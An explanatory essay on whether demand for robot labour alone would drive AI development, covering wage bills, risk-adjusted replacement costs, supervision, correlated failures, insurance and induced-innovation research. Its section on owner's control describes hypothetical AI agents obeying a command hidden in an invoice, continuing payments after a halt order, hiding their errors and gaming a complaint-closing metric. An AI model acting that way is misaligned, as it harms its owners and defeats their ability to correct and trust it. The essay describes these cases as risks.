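# Would demand for robot labour alone drive AI development, and when would that demand hold?

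## What does the argument claim?

Robot labour is work that a machine does in place of a person. The machine may be a physical robot in a warehouse or software that answers customers' emails. Economists call shifting a task from a person to a machine automation, and employers did it long before computers existed. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of tasks that employers can automate, because AI systems can read, write, program and plan. Some of these systems are AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file, instead of only giving an answer.

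Firms pay people to work, so they would buy a machine that did the same work for less, and anyone able to build one has a reason to try. The claim is that this demand for robot labour would be enough to make companies build AI systems and keep improving them, even if no scientist were curious about intelligence, no state feared a rival and nobody wanted AI for anything else.

Keep the Future Human, an essay that warns against the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), makes the core commercial argument. AGI means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to the essay, companies want AGI, and not just better software, because it could replace workers one for one. This is partly an inference, since the essay says most companies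 and investors avoid discussing this motive in public.

### The argument in steps

1. Labour is the largest cost in the economy.
2. A machine that does the same work as a person is worth up to the wage it saves.
3. Whoever sells the machine can keep part of that saving.
4. Firms will therefore build such machines, and go on improving them, for profit alone.
5. All of this holds provided that buyers trust the machines to serve their owners.

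Across a whole economy, the purchases that firms make from each other cancel out, and pay for workers is more than half of what remains. The rest is mostly profit, rent and interest for people who own things. Step 1 looks wrong from inside many firms because the price of what they buy includes other firms' wages. A supermarket spends far more on stock than on staff, but the price of that stock covers the wages of farm workers, drivers and packers further up the chain.

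Steps 2 and 3 are arithmetic. Suppose a clerk who pays invoices costs an employer $50,000 a year, and a program can do the whole job. The employer still spends $5,000 a year on someone to check the program's work, so the program is worth at most $45,000 a year to the employer. If the seller spends $10,000 a year on the computers that run it, the employer and seller have $35,000 a year to divide. At a price of $30,000 a year, the seller makes $20,000 and the employer saves $15,000.

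Let *w* be the yearly cost of the worker, *c* the buyer's own cost of using the machine, *s* the seller's cost of supplying it and *p* the price. The buyer gains *w* − *c* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. Some price benefits both whenever *w* − *c* is greater than *s*. Competition determines who gains more. If many sellers offer equally good programs, *p* falls towards *s*, and most of the saving goes to the buyers and eventually to their customers.

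Step 4 adds the cost of inventing the program, which the developer has to pay before the first sale. If the program replaces a million clerks and earns the developer $20,000 a year for each clerk it replaces, the developer makes $20 billion a year. That prospect can justify a very large research budget. Economists use the term "induced innovation" for invention aimed at saving an input that has become costly or scarce, which in this case is labour.

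All of these steps depend on what economists call derived demand, which is demand for something because of what it produces. A firm wants clerks or programs because they do work, such as paying suppliers, that lets it go on making goods customers want. Workers and machines therefore compete for the same money, and both lose it if customers stop spending. Cheaper labour can also increase demand for the firm's goods, because a firm with lower costs can cut its prices and sell more. How much more it sells depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. If a one per cent rise in price cuts sales by two per cent, the elasticity is −2, and a one per cent price cut raises sales by about two per cent.

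The machine in the example is a full replacement, meaning it does a whole job and needs a person only for the checking. A tool that helps the clerk work faster saves only part of a wage. According to *Keep the Future Human*, AI companies believe that customers will not pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool but will pay that much to replace an employee.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates what the difference might be worth to a whole economy by modelling two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World" AI only assists people, while in "Agent World" it can replace them and copy itself. Across many simulated runs with different assumptions, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's on average (the median was 2.6) and was three to four times as large by 2045.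 Tool World grew faster in about two per cent of runs, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

Sytsma acknowledges that much of that gap comes from the model's setup, in which the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The figures also measure gains to the economy, not what a seller of agents could charge. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, so step 5 is a premise of the estimate.

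### How large is the world's wage bill?

A wage bill is the total that a firm, an industry or the world pays for labour. Nobody adds up every wage in the world, so the usual method is to multiply the value of everything the world produces by the share that goes to workers.

The first number comes from the International Monetary Fund. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates. For the second, the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* gives labour's share of world output in 2025 as 52.6 per cent, down from 53.0 per cent in 2015. So:

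$118.2 trillion × 0.526 ≈ $62 trillion

The figure for 2026 should be higher. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the IMF's October forecasts, puts world output above $128 trillion this year. If labour's share stays the same, labour income would be about $67 trillion.

In April 2025 Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do jobs, put its market at a similar sum, about $60 trillion a year worldwide, including $18 trillion in the United States. The US figure is also roughly right. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of US output at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Voronoi gives US output as $32.6 trillion, so labour's share comes to about $17 trillion.

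"Wage bill" is a slightly loose name for the $62 trillion. According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, the measure behind the United Nations figure counts wages, benefits and employers' social contributions, plus the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their work. Employers' contributions belong in the sum because an employer who replaces a worker stops paying them too. Including self-employed income is harder to justify. Nobody pays a wage to a farmer who works the family's own land, so no employer saves one by buying a machine to do the work. Employers therefore pay less than $62 trillion, by an unknown amount.

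The choice of exchange rate affects the estimate more than the definition does. Many prices are lower in poor countries, and economists often correct for this with purchasing power parity, which values the same goods alike wherever people buy them. On that basis, the IMF puts world output in 2025 at $210 trillion, and labour's share would be about $111 trillion. The lower figure, at market exchange rates, is the relevant one for a company selling machines, because an employer in a poor country saves only the wage it actually pays, converted at the market rate.

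Divided among the 3.6 billion workers counted by the United Nations, $62 trillion is about $17,000 a year each, though pay differs enormously between countries. The total is the most that robot labour could replace at today's wages, and a poor forecast of anyone's sales. But if sellers of AI took in even five per cent of it, they would collect about $3 trillion a year.

### What does "alone" mean?

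The claim is that demand for robot labour would be enough to drive AI development even if there were no other motive. Other motives may also be at work.

People develop AI for many reasons besides demand for robot labour. Keep the Future Human describes AI as mainly an academic subject, driven by curiosity, until large companies took over in the last half-decade or so. The companies hope to sell new digital products in every sector at once. Governments talk of economic and scientific leadership and, according to the essay, their military and intelligence officials worry in private about who will develop very powerful AI first. The essay also describes a motive few people admit to, the wish to control who may use such AI and for what. These motives count against the claim only if the money or the ideas would have run out without them.

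The claim comes in three versions, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

The first claim is that demand for robot labour would have *started* AI development. This claim is counterfactual. It supposes that investors would have paid for early research in the hope of saving wages much later. Even if curiosity in fact started AI development, as Keep the Future Human says, the hope of saving wages might still have done so eventually.

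The second version is that demand would *sustain* development, because selling robot labour would bring in enough money to pay for the next capable systems, however today's came about. This is mostly a question about revenue and investment, so it is the easiest of the three to check.

The third version is that demand would carry AI *beyond human ability*, towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The five steps support this version less than they first seem to, because a saved wage only sets the value of a machine that does the same work as a person. A machine that does better work than any person needs a buyer who will pay for the improvement. Research may supply such buyers, since it is paid work that produces new technology, including better AI. In Sytsma's model, the largest gains came where AI agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research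 workforce. By 2045, those economies were growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World. Some people go further than all three versions and hold that full automation is inevitable.

### What do buyers have to trust?

The condition in step 5 concerns the owner's control, meaning the ability of whoever owns or hires a machine to direct, predict, correct and stop it. Control affects *c*, the buyer's cost of using the machine. Suppose the invoice program has a one per cent chance each year of sending $5 million to the wrong accounts. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, as much as the clerk's wage, and no employer who knew this would want the program even if it were free. Mechanize made a related point from the seller's side in 2025, when models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans. The company considered these among the failings that kept most of the value of automation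 out of reach.

Owner's control has four parts, and the invoice program could fail in any of them.

| Part of owner's control | How the invoice program could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The machine follows instructions | It pays a supplier whom the owner told it not to pay |
| It behaves predictably | It handles a thousand invoices correctly, then treats an ordinary one in a way nobody expected |
| The owner can stop it | It goes on sending payments after the owner orders a halt |
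| Outsiders cannot take it over | A fraudster hides a command in the text of an invoice, and the program obeys it |

A program can have one part without the others. The fraudster in the last row succeeds because the program follows instructions well but is bad at telling who gave them. A program that halts on command may still do a lot of damage before anyone thinks to stop it.

Alignment is a match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it works for want, and misalignment is a gap between the two. Developers train a modern system rather than writing out its aims line by line. They run it on many examples and tasks and automatically adjust it towards whatever scores well, so it can end up pursuing something they did not intend. For example, if a firm trains an agent to deal with complaints and scores it on the number it closes, the agent may learn to close complaints without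 solving anybody's problem.

Misalignment differs from ordinary error. A program that misreads a 7 as a 1 has made an ordinary error, and a more capable program will make fewer of them. A program that has learned to hide its misreadings, because training did not penalize hidden errors, is misaligned. Making it more capable may only make it better at hiding them.

Alignment, which describes what the machine pursues, is also different from control, which describes what the owner can do about it. A firm may control a misaligned program by limiting what it can access and reviewing everything it does. A well-aligned program needs less of this supervision, though an outsider might still hijack it.

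Both terms, as step 5 uses them, also leave out everyone except the owner. When a program's faults hurt the buyer, the buyer can pay less or go elsewhere, so the seller has a reason to fix them. Some people expect this pressure, called market discipline, to give customers obedient machines. But the seller faces no such pressure when a program faithfully helps its owner cheat other people, because the buyer has no complaint. The losses of the people cheated are an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person making the decision.

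## When does it pay a firm to replace a worker with a machine?

A firm that is thinking of replacing a worker has to compare the wage with everything the machine would cost, including the damage it might do. As before, *w* is the yearly cost of the worker. The other letters now have new meanings: *c* is the yearly cost of the machine, including the seller's price, and *s* is the yearly cost of the people who supervise it. The machine has a probability *p* of failing badly in any given year, and a bad failure costs the firm *L*. Failures then cost *pL* a year on average, and the firm saves money by switching if:

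*c* + *s* + *pL* < *w*

Solving for *p* gives the highest risk the firm can tolerate, at which the machine costs exactly as much as the worker:

*p*\* = (*w* − *c* − *s*) / *L*

Suppose the worker costs $60,000 a year, the machine $10,000 and the supervision $15,000. The firm saves $35,000 a year if nothing goes wrong. It can tolerate a 3.5 per cent risk of failure a year, or about one failure in 29 years, if a failure would cost $1 million, but only 0.35 per cent, or one failure in nearly 300 years, if it would cost $10 million.

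The size of the possible loss matters far more here than the price of the machine. Making the machine free would raise *p*\* only from 3.5 to 4.5 per cent in the $1 million case. But if the firm limited the machine's access to money so that no failure could cost more than $100,000, the machine would be worth having even with a 35 per cent chance of failing each year.

A higher wage also raises *p*\*, but firms often pay high wages in jobs where mistakes are expensive, so *L* may rise too. *L* includes only the firm's own losses, not harm to outsiders.

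### How reliable does the machine have to be?

An AI agent that acts all day has many chances to fail, so keeping its risk to 3.5 per cent a year requires a very low error rate per action. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, gives the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* actions as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the probability that each action does harm. If an agent makes 100 risky decisions a day, 250 days a year, it can make a harmful mistake in no more than about one decision in 700,000 to stay under 3.5 per cent a year. To stay under 0.35 per cent, the limit is about one in seven million.

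The firm also has to estimate *p*. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 3.5 per cent a year, it would need about 85 machine-years of work without a serious failure, and for 0.35 per cent about 855. A seller with thousands of copies in use could collect that record within months, but the record is much weaker evidence if the copies tend to fail together or the seller keeps changing the model. Nagaraj and Lee add that harmful actions are rare and that attackers try to make any past estimate of *h* obsolete.

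### The worker's mistakes count too

People also pay the wrong supplier, fall ill and quit. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, put risk on both sides of the comparison. In their model a firm lowers its cost by moving a task from a person to an AI agent exactly when:

*C*′ + *λR*′ < *C* + *λR*

*C*′ and *C* are the direct costs of the AI agent and the person, *R*′ and *R* are their risks, and *λ* is the weight the firm puts on risk. If the risks are average yearly losses in dollars and *λ* is 1, this is the earlier rule with the worker's own expected losses added to the wage. Suppose the $60,000 worker has a one per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The worker's expected cost is then $70,000, and the highest tolerable risk for the machine rises from 3.5 to 4.5 per cent. A *λ* above 1 means the firm weighs losses more heavily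 than their average size would justify.

Banerjee and colleagues divide the risk of using a machine into errors, legal exposure and damage to the firm's reputation, and let each firm weight these differently. A hospital and an online shop could therefore make opposite choices about the same system at the same price.

The condition is close to a truism, since it amounts to choosing whichever option costs less once the firm has counted everything. The model also simplifies by assuming that the work is worth the same whoever does it and that costs are linear. Handing over half a task therefore saves half as much as handing over all of it, and the whole task goes to the cheaper side unless some outside rule prevents it. The model takes the risks as given and does not cover how much a firm should spend on reducing them. *C*′ includes the cost of supervision.

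Banerjee and colleagues also show that once AI is cheaper for a task, the firm never switches back to the human. They assume that the AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, that the human's stays fixed and that switching between them costs almost nothing. The first assumption could fail if one expensive accident showed that the firm had underestimated *R*′.

### How much of the saving does supervision use up?

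Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat supervision as a separate cost in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. In their model, a task takes a person one hour. An AI system does it with some computing power plus *v* hours of paid human time for checking and correction, and the firm uses the AI if the two together cost no more than an hour's wage. The computing can therefore cost at most (1 − *v*) times the hourly wage. If *v* is a quarter, supervising an AI that does a $60,000 job costs $15,000, as in the example above. Because the checkers also earn wages, a general rise in pay makes supervision more expensive as well as making replacement more attractive.

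In their model, every result the firm uses is acceptable, so there are no disasters. Combining their supervision cost with the earlier rule quickly eliminates the margin for failure. The worker still costs $60,000 and the machine $10,000.

| Supervision per year | Saving before failures | *p*\* if a failure costs $1 million | *p*\* if a failure costs $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $50,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
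| $15,000 | $35,000 | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| $30,000 | $20,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| $45,000 | $5,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $50,000 | $0 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the firm gains nothing from switching, even if the machine never fails. A firm can easily end up in this position. If a specialist paid $150,000 a year spends a third of the year checking the machine's work, the checking costs $50,000.

Firms pay for supervision because it lowers the expected loss. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, look for the level of automation that minimises the total cost of automation, oversight and expected loss. They split the expected loss into the chance that the system fails, the chance that the failure does harm before anyone stops it (which oversight reduces), and the size of the harm.

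Suppose a harmful failure costs $1 million and, with $15,000 of supervision, the machine has a three per cent chance of causing one. The total cost is $55,000: $10,000 for the machine, $15,000 for supervision and $30,000 in expected losses from failure. If another $10,000 of supervision cuts the risk to one per cent, the total falls to $45,000. If a further $10,000 only halves the remaining risk, the total rises to $50,000, so the firm should stop at $25,000 of supervision.

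Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect supervision to become the main limit on automation. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of doing a task by machine, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They think this explains why chatbots, images and short pieces of code were adopted first, since a person can check them in seconds. They also expect firms to be tempted to skip the checking. A firm that stops supervising is certain to save $15,000 this year, but may not learn for years how much *p* has risen.

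The contrast is probably too sharp for some jobs. Ordinary software can check that an invoice matches an order, at almost no cost. But it can't judge whether the firm should have placed the order. The obvious way to make that check cheap is to have a second AI do it, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the two systems may miss the same errors.

### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

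Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, imagines a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). The example leaves out supervision and failures, and the robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours of work. Binder assumes it works around the clock, 168 hours a week, so this takes six weeks. On a single 40-hour shift it would take 25 weeks. Binder describes the robot as a substitute for one worker, but a firm needs more than four full-time workers to staff a post day and night, so the six-week figure applies only where the firm was already paying for all those hours.

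On one shift, a worker at $30 an hour costs $60,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. A $30,000 robot that lasts three years costs $10,000 a year, ignoring electricity, repairs and interest. If someone spends a quarter of each hour supervising the robot, the saving falls from $30 to $22.50 an hour, which covers the robot's price in 33 weeks. A 3.5 per cent yearly risk of a $1 million failure adds an average cost of $17.50 an hour. The saving then drops to $5 an hour and takes three years to cover the robot's price, which is as long as the robot lasts.

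Binder's hardware price of $30,000 is plausible. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. But Binder's price assumes that factories make as many robots as they now make cars, and the whole example assumes an AI that can run the robot as competently as a person would. If both assumptions hold, the decision will depend on how closely people have to watch the robot and how much damage it can do, and hardly at all on its price.

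### What if every copy fails at once?

Suppose a firm replaces a thousand workers with a thousand copies of one machine. Each copy has a one per cent chance a year of a failure that costs $1 million. The average loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year, whether the copies fail separately or all together.

If the machines fail separately, about ten fail in a typical year, and the total loss is between $4 million and $16 million in roughly 19 years out of 20. The firm can plan for that because it saves $35 million a year before failures. If the machines can only fail all at once, through a shared fault, the firm loses nothing in most years but has a one per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion, which is almost 29 years of savings. Over ten years, the chance of such a loss is nearly ten per cent.

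The machines pass the rule in both cases, since one per cent is well below 3.5 per cent. But the rule uses only averages, which are a poor guide for a firm that won't survive the bad year. Such a firm also needs to check whether it could pay for the largest loss that one fault could cause.

The American trading firm Knight Capital shows how fast an automated error can do damage. Srivastava and Sah describe how, on 1 August 2012, it installed new trading software with an error that reactivated disused code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, nearly all of its capital, and another company later bought it. Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, but that figure depends on their assumption about how often oversight would have worked, so the case is better evidence about speed than about the value of oversight. A bad instruction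 can also mislead a thousand clerks, but they take longer to act on it, and one of them may question it.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated AI agents that deal with customers and calculated how much money a firm would have to set aside to cover its recoverable losses 99 times out of 100. For a single agent, the firm needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256 agents that failed independently, it needed only $153 per agent, because good and bad luck averaged out. When all 256 used the same underlying model and so shared its faults, it needed $782 per agent, about five times as much. The parameters are illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

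Buying from several suppliers may help less than one would expect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that when AI models traded in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more likely to go wrong together than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds outside finance, but evidence from other settings points the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

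Firms usually insure against rare, large losses. An insurer collects a premium somewhat above *pL* from many firms and pays the few that have a failure, which works as long as the failures are mostly independent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a fault in a shared model.

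Kalinich also helped to write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the report describes a scenario in which one severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The figure is not a forecast, and AIUC would gain if more firms bought specialist cover. But other insurers are acting on similar worries, and some have begun to exclude generative AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that hit many firms at once. Without insurance or a backstop, a firm has to cover a year of billion-dollar losses from its own capital.

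### Handing over one job or every job

The rule applies to one job at a time, and a firm might wonder whether to trust a machine with every job if it passes the test in many. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study this choice for an owner who can either make decisions herself or leave them to an AI agent. The agent may be better informed than she is, and its goals may differ from hers. It may also have options she lacks, which the authors call its reach.

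They prove that she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the agent shares every preference between actions that she would have after learning exactly what it believes and wants. A single disagreement about two actions breaks this condition, because one of the decisions she hands over might be a choice between just those two, and she would do better to make that choice herself.

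The proof assumes that the owner and the agent both maximize expected utility, meaning that they choose the action with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and that the range of possible actions is wide enough to include the awkward choice. Real AI systems may not behave so consistently. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if such a well-understood agent is hard to trust with everything, an opaque one must be harder. That seems right, but it isn't part of the theorem. Few human employees would meet the theorem's standard, and firms get by without giving anyone unlimited authority.

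The owner can tolerate more misalignment for particular kinds of decision, depending on what she gains in return. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −$5, $3 or $8. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and makes $2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding for her. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would earn her $2.33 on average. But Bob is equally likely to value opening the box at $4 more or $3 less than she does, so he opens it too often or too rarely. His choices therefore earn her $1.92 on average, and she does better deciding for herself.

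An agent's wider reach can instead make delegating worthwhile. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and makes an average of $0.67 per box. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, and averages $1.90. He could charge her $1 a box and she would still come out ahead. Herrmann and colleagues note that wider reach can also make things much worse if it gives the agent access to worse options. A firm that gives an agent access to its bank account gives it both better and worse options.

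To make these calculations, the owner has to estimate how likely different decisions are to come up and how likely the agent is to have particular aims. The paper's scoring method also applies only to choices between accepting and refusing a gamble. Estimating the probabilities is harder in practice than meeting this second condition, because an agent that has learned to hide its aims will look safer to the owner than it is.

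## Do costly or scarce workers call forth new machines?

Higher wages make a firm more willing to buy existing machines. For demand to drive AI development, high wages must also lead someone to invent new ones. The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that they do, an effect known as induced innovation.

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) models this idea. A firm compares the price of renting a machine with *W*/*A*, where *W* is the wage and *A* is a worker's output relative to the machine's. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and works three times as fast as the machine. The firm pays $10 in wages for what the machine does in an hour, so it will rent the machine only for less than $10 an hour. If the wage rises to $36, the limit rises to $12, and the firm starts renting machines that cost $11. Economists call this adoption, the use of a technology that already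 exists.

Each industry has one developer, who invents its machines and decides how many of its tasks to automate. Each further task costs more to automate than the last, so the developer stops when the next one would cost more than it earned. A higher wage increases what customers save on every automated task, so the developer automates more of them.

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, point out that the adoption caused by a wage rise must end once every firm has the machine. Invention can continue after that, because each new machine gives later inventors something to build on.

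A shortage of workers can also discourage invention. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) shows that the effect depends on what the invention does. A tomato harvester lets a farm bring in the same crop with fewer workers, so it is worth more when workers are scarce. A new fertiliser lets each worker produce more, so it is worth more when workers are plentiful. AI can do either. A shortage of clerks should raise demand for a program that replaces clerks and lower demand for one that only assists them.

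San cites the historians H. J. Habakkuk, who argued that a shortage of labour sped up American technology in the 19th century, and Robert Allen, who argued that high wages largely explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. But any two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of wages. More recent studies compare large numbers of firms, countries or crops.

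### What machine makers did when their customers' wages rose

Hémous and colleagues studied firms that patent machinery. To identify which patents describe automation, they searched about 268,000 European patent applications for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labour". Because "automatic" can also describe things that don't replace workers, such as a car's transmission, they counted it and related words only if they appeared at least five times, or repeatedly alongside words such as "welding" or "warehouse".

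Hémous and colleagues then classified types of technology instead of individual patents, using the detailed technical codes that patent offices give every invention. They treated a code as automation if more than 48 per cent of its patents used one of their terms, which was true of about one code in twenty. Any patent in the world with such a code counted as an automation patent. This method misclassifies some patents but covers those whose text was unavailable. Data from American industries support the classification. Between 1980 and 1998, industries that used more automation-heavy machinery lost more routine work, and labour's share of their income fell further.

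A machine maker cares about the wages its customers pay, and many of its customers are abroad. Siemens, the biggest innovator in the sample, earned only 14 per cent of its 2018 revenue in Germany. Hémous and colleagues had no records of who bought each firm's machines, so they looked at where the firm had patented its machinery between 1971 and 1994. Patents cost money, and firms seldom pay for one in a country where they don't expect to sell. These patents, with an adjustment for the size of each economy, gave every country a weight for every firm. For a firm with half its weight on the United States, 30 per cent on Germany and 20 per cent on Japan:

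customers' wage = 0.5 × US wage + 0.3 × German wage + 0.2 × Japanese wage

The study compared the automation patents of 3,236 firms from 1997 to 2011 with the wages each firm's customers paid two years earlier, using labour costs in 41 countries. These firms accounted for 53.5 per cent of the world's automation patents in machinery, counting only inventions with patent applications in at least two countries. The stricter versions of the test compare firms from the same country in the same year. A German tax reform, for example, can't explain why one German firm patents more than another, but a wage rise in Italy might, if only one of them sells there.

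Hémous and colleagues found that when low-skill labour costs rose by one per cent, firms filed 2.2 to 5.3 per cent more automation patents, depending on which of nine versions of the test the researchers used. They summarise this as an elasticity of 2 to 5, and the version of the paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2025 gives the same range. They count people without a high-school diploma as low-skill and graduates as high-skill. When high-skill labour costs rose, automation patents fell. The table applies the nine estimates to a 10 per cent rise in low-skill labour costs.

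| Customers' labour costs that rise by 10 per cent | Change in automation patents |
| --- | --- |
| Low-skill only | 24 to 66 per cent more |
| High-skill only | 14 to 35 per cent fewer |
| Both | Between 5 per cent fewer and 26 per cent more |

The effects in the first row are more than ten times the elasticities because the one per cent rises compound. The last row is the sum of the two elasticities in each version of the test. It weakens the simple claim that high pay brings machines, because firms responded mainly to the cost of low-skill workers relative to graduates. When everybody's pay rose together, the response was much smaller, and in two of the nine versions it was negative.

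A business boom might also raise both wages and orders for machines, without the higher wages causing the orders. If so, the same firms should also have filed more patents for machinery that doesn't automate anything, but Hémous and colleagues found little sign of this. Their nine estimates for other machinery are all positive but small, and only one is statistically significant, at the lenient 10 per cent level. The estimates are also imprecise, so a modest effect is possible.

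A pattern like this could also arise by chance, since many firms sell to the same few countries. To test this, Hémous and colleagues gave each country the wage history of a randomly chosen one, so that Germany might get Canada's, and repeated this 4,000 times. In eight of the nine versions, the random wage histories produced a result as strong as the real one less than 10 per cent of the time. The timing is also consistent with wages influencing patents, since the effect was strongest two years after a wage change, and wages several years in the future were not significantly related to patents.

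Hémous and colleagues found clear evidence that inventions build on one another. In one simulation, they permanently cut the pay gap between graduates and low-skill workers by 10 per cent from 1995. Automation's share of machinery patents over the following years rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points. The wage change alone accounted for 2.0 points, and the other 2.3 came from the growing stock of knowledge. The actual share rose by 4.4 points over the period. They warn against reading the simulation as a prediction, because new machines would change wages.

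### Testing the effect with changes in the law

Governments sometimes change the cost of labour directly, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect. Hémous and colleagues repeated their test with minimum wages in 22 countries and again found more automation patents where customers' labour became more expensive. The effect was less certain when they looked only at foreign minimum wages.

Minimum wage rises had a similar effect within the United States, according to research that Amrita Nain and Yan Wang summarise for the Cato Institute, a think tank. They studied state and federal rises between 1987 and 2017, which averaged 13.4 per cent. Larger rises led firms based in the state to file more automation patents, but not more patents of other kinds. The pattern also held when they compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, where firms faced much the same economy.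 Small firms in the manufacturing and information industries accounted for the increase.

Germany's Hartz reforms, which took effect between 2003 and 2005, made low-skill labour cheaper by loosening the rules on temporary work, cutting social contributions for low-paid jobs and reducing long-term unemployment benefits. Low-skill labour costs stopped rising while graduates' pay kept growing. If expensive labour encourages automation, the reforms should have discouraged it.

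Hémous and colleagues compared foreign firms that depended more or less on the German market, leaving out German firms because the reforms could have affected them in other ways. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patents grew 27.1 per cent less at a firm with a tenth of its market exposure in Germany than at a firm with none. The pattern was the same when they compared automation patents with the firms' other machinery patents. The gap began to close after 2010, either because the effect of the reforms was temporary or because of the financial crisis.

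They consider the size of this effect consistent with their main result. Compared with the rest of the world, low-skill pay in Germany fell by 12.3 per cent relative to graduates' pay, which at an elasticity of 2.5 implies a 30.8 per cent drop in automation patents. But this calculation seems to ignore how much of each firm's market is in Germany. A firm with a tenth of its market there experiences only a tenth of the German wage change, so the same elasticity predicts a drop of about three per cent. The actual drop was nine times as large. Either something besides wages was discouraging automation at firms that sold to Germany, or one of the two estimates is badly wrong. The reforms are therefore good evidence that cheaper labour reduces automation, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

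### Ageing countries build more robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that older workers are less suited to manual production work, so an ageing workforce leaves factories short of people who can do it and raises those workers' pay.

The study measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55 between 1990 and 2025, which is partly a forecast. Across 60 countries, a rise of 10 percentage points in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more industrial robots added per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014. The average country added about three per thousand over that period. Ageing alone accounts for about 35 per cent of the differences between countries in how many robots they added.

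A country's age structure could depend on its technology, for instance if young people emigrate when factories automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 to predict how much each country would age, since robots didn't affect how many children parents chose to have in the 1950s. The estimate hardly changed when they used these predictions.

Their main estimate is that the United States would have closed half of its robot gap with Germany if its population had aged as fast as Germany's. Giving more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors raises the figure to about 80 per cent, the number MIT News reported. Acemoglu told MIT News that much of the investment in robotics comes from labour shortages rather than from robots being the next "amazing frontier".

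Besides using robot numbers to measure adoption, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured invention by counting American patents granted to inventors in 69 countries. An extra 20 points of ageing, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, was associated with 24 per cent more robotics patents relative to all patents. This result is less secure than the one for robot adoption, because the estimate for all 69 countries fell by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant when they also adjusted for the size of each country's manufacturing sector and its total number of patents. It did hold up among the richer countries of the OECD. Patents for computers, software, nanotechnology and drugs showed no such increase with ageing.

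The machines spread beyond the countries that needed them first. Firms installed about 381,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2017, and more than 80 per cent of them came from Germany and Japan. Employers facing a labour shortage in a few rich countries can therefore fund inventions that employers everywhere can buy, including those with no shortage.

### What farms did when their workers left

After the Mississippi flooded in 1927, many Black families left the affected counties for good, and farms there suddenly lost large numbers of workers. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2014) found that landowners in those counties then modernised their farms and invested more in equipment than landowners in similar counties nearby. This is evidence of adoption rather than invention, since the landowners were buying machinery, not designing it.

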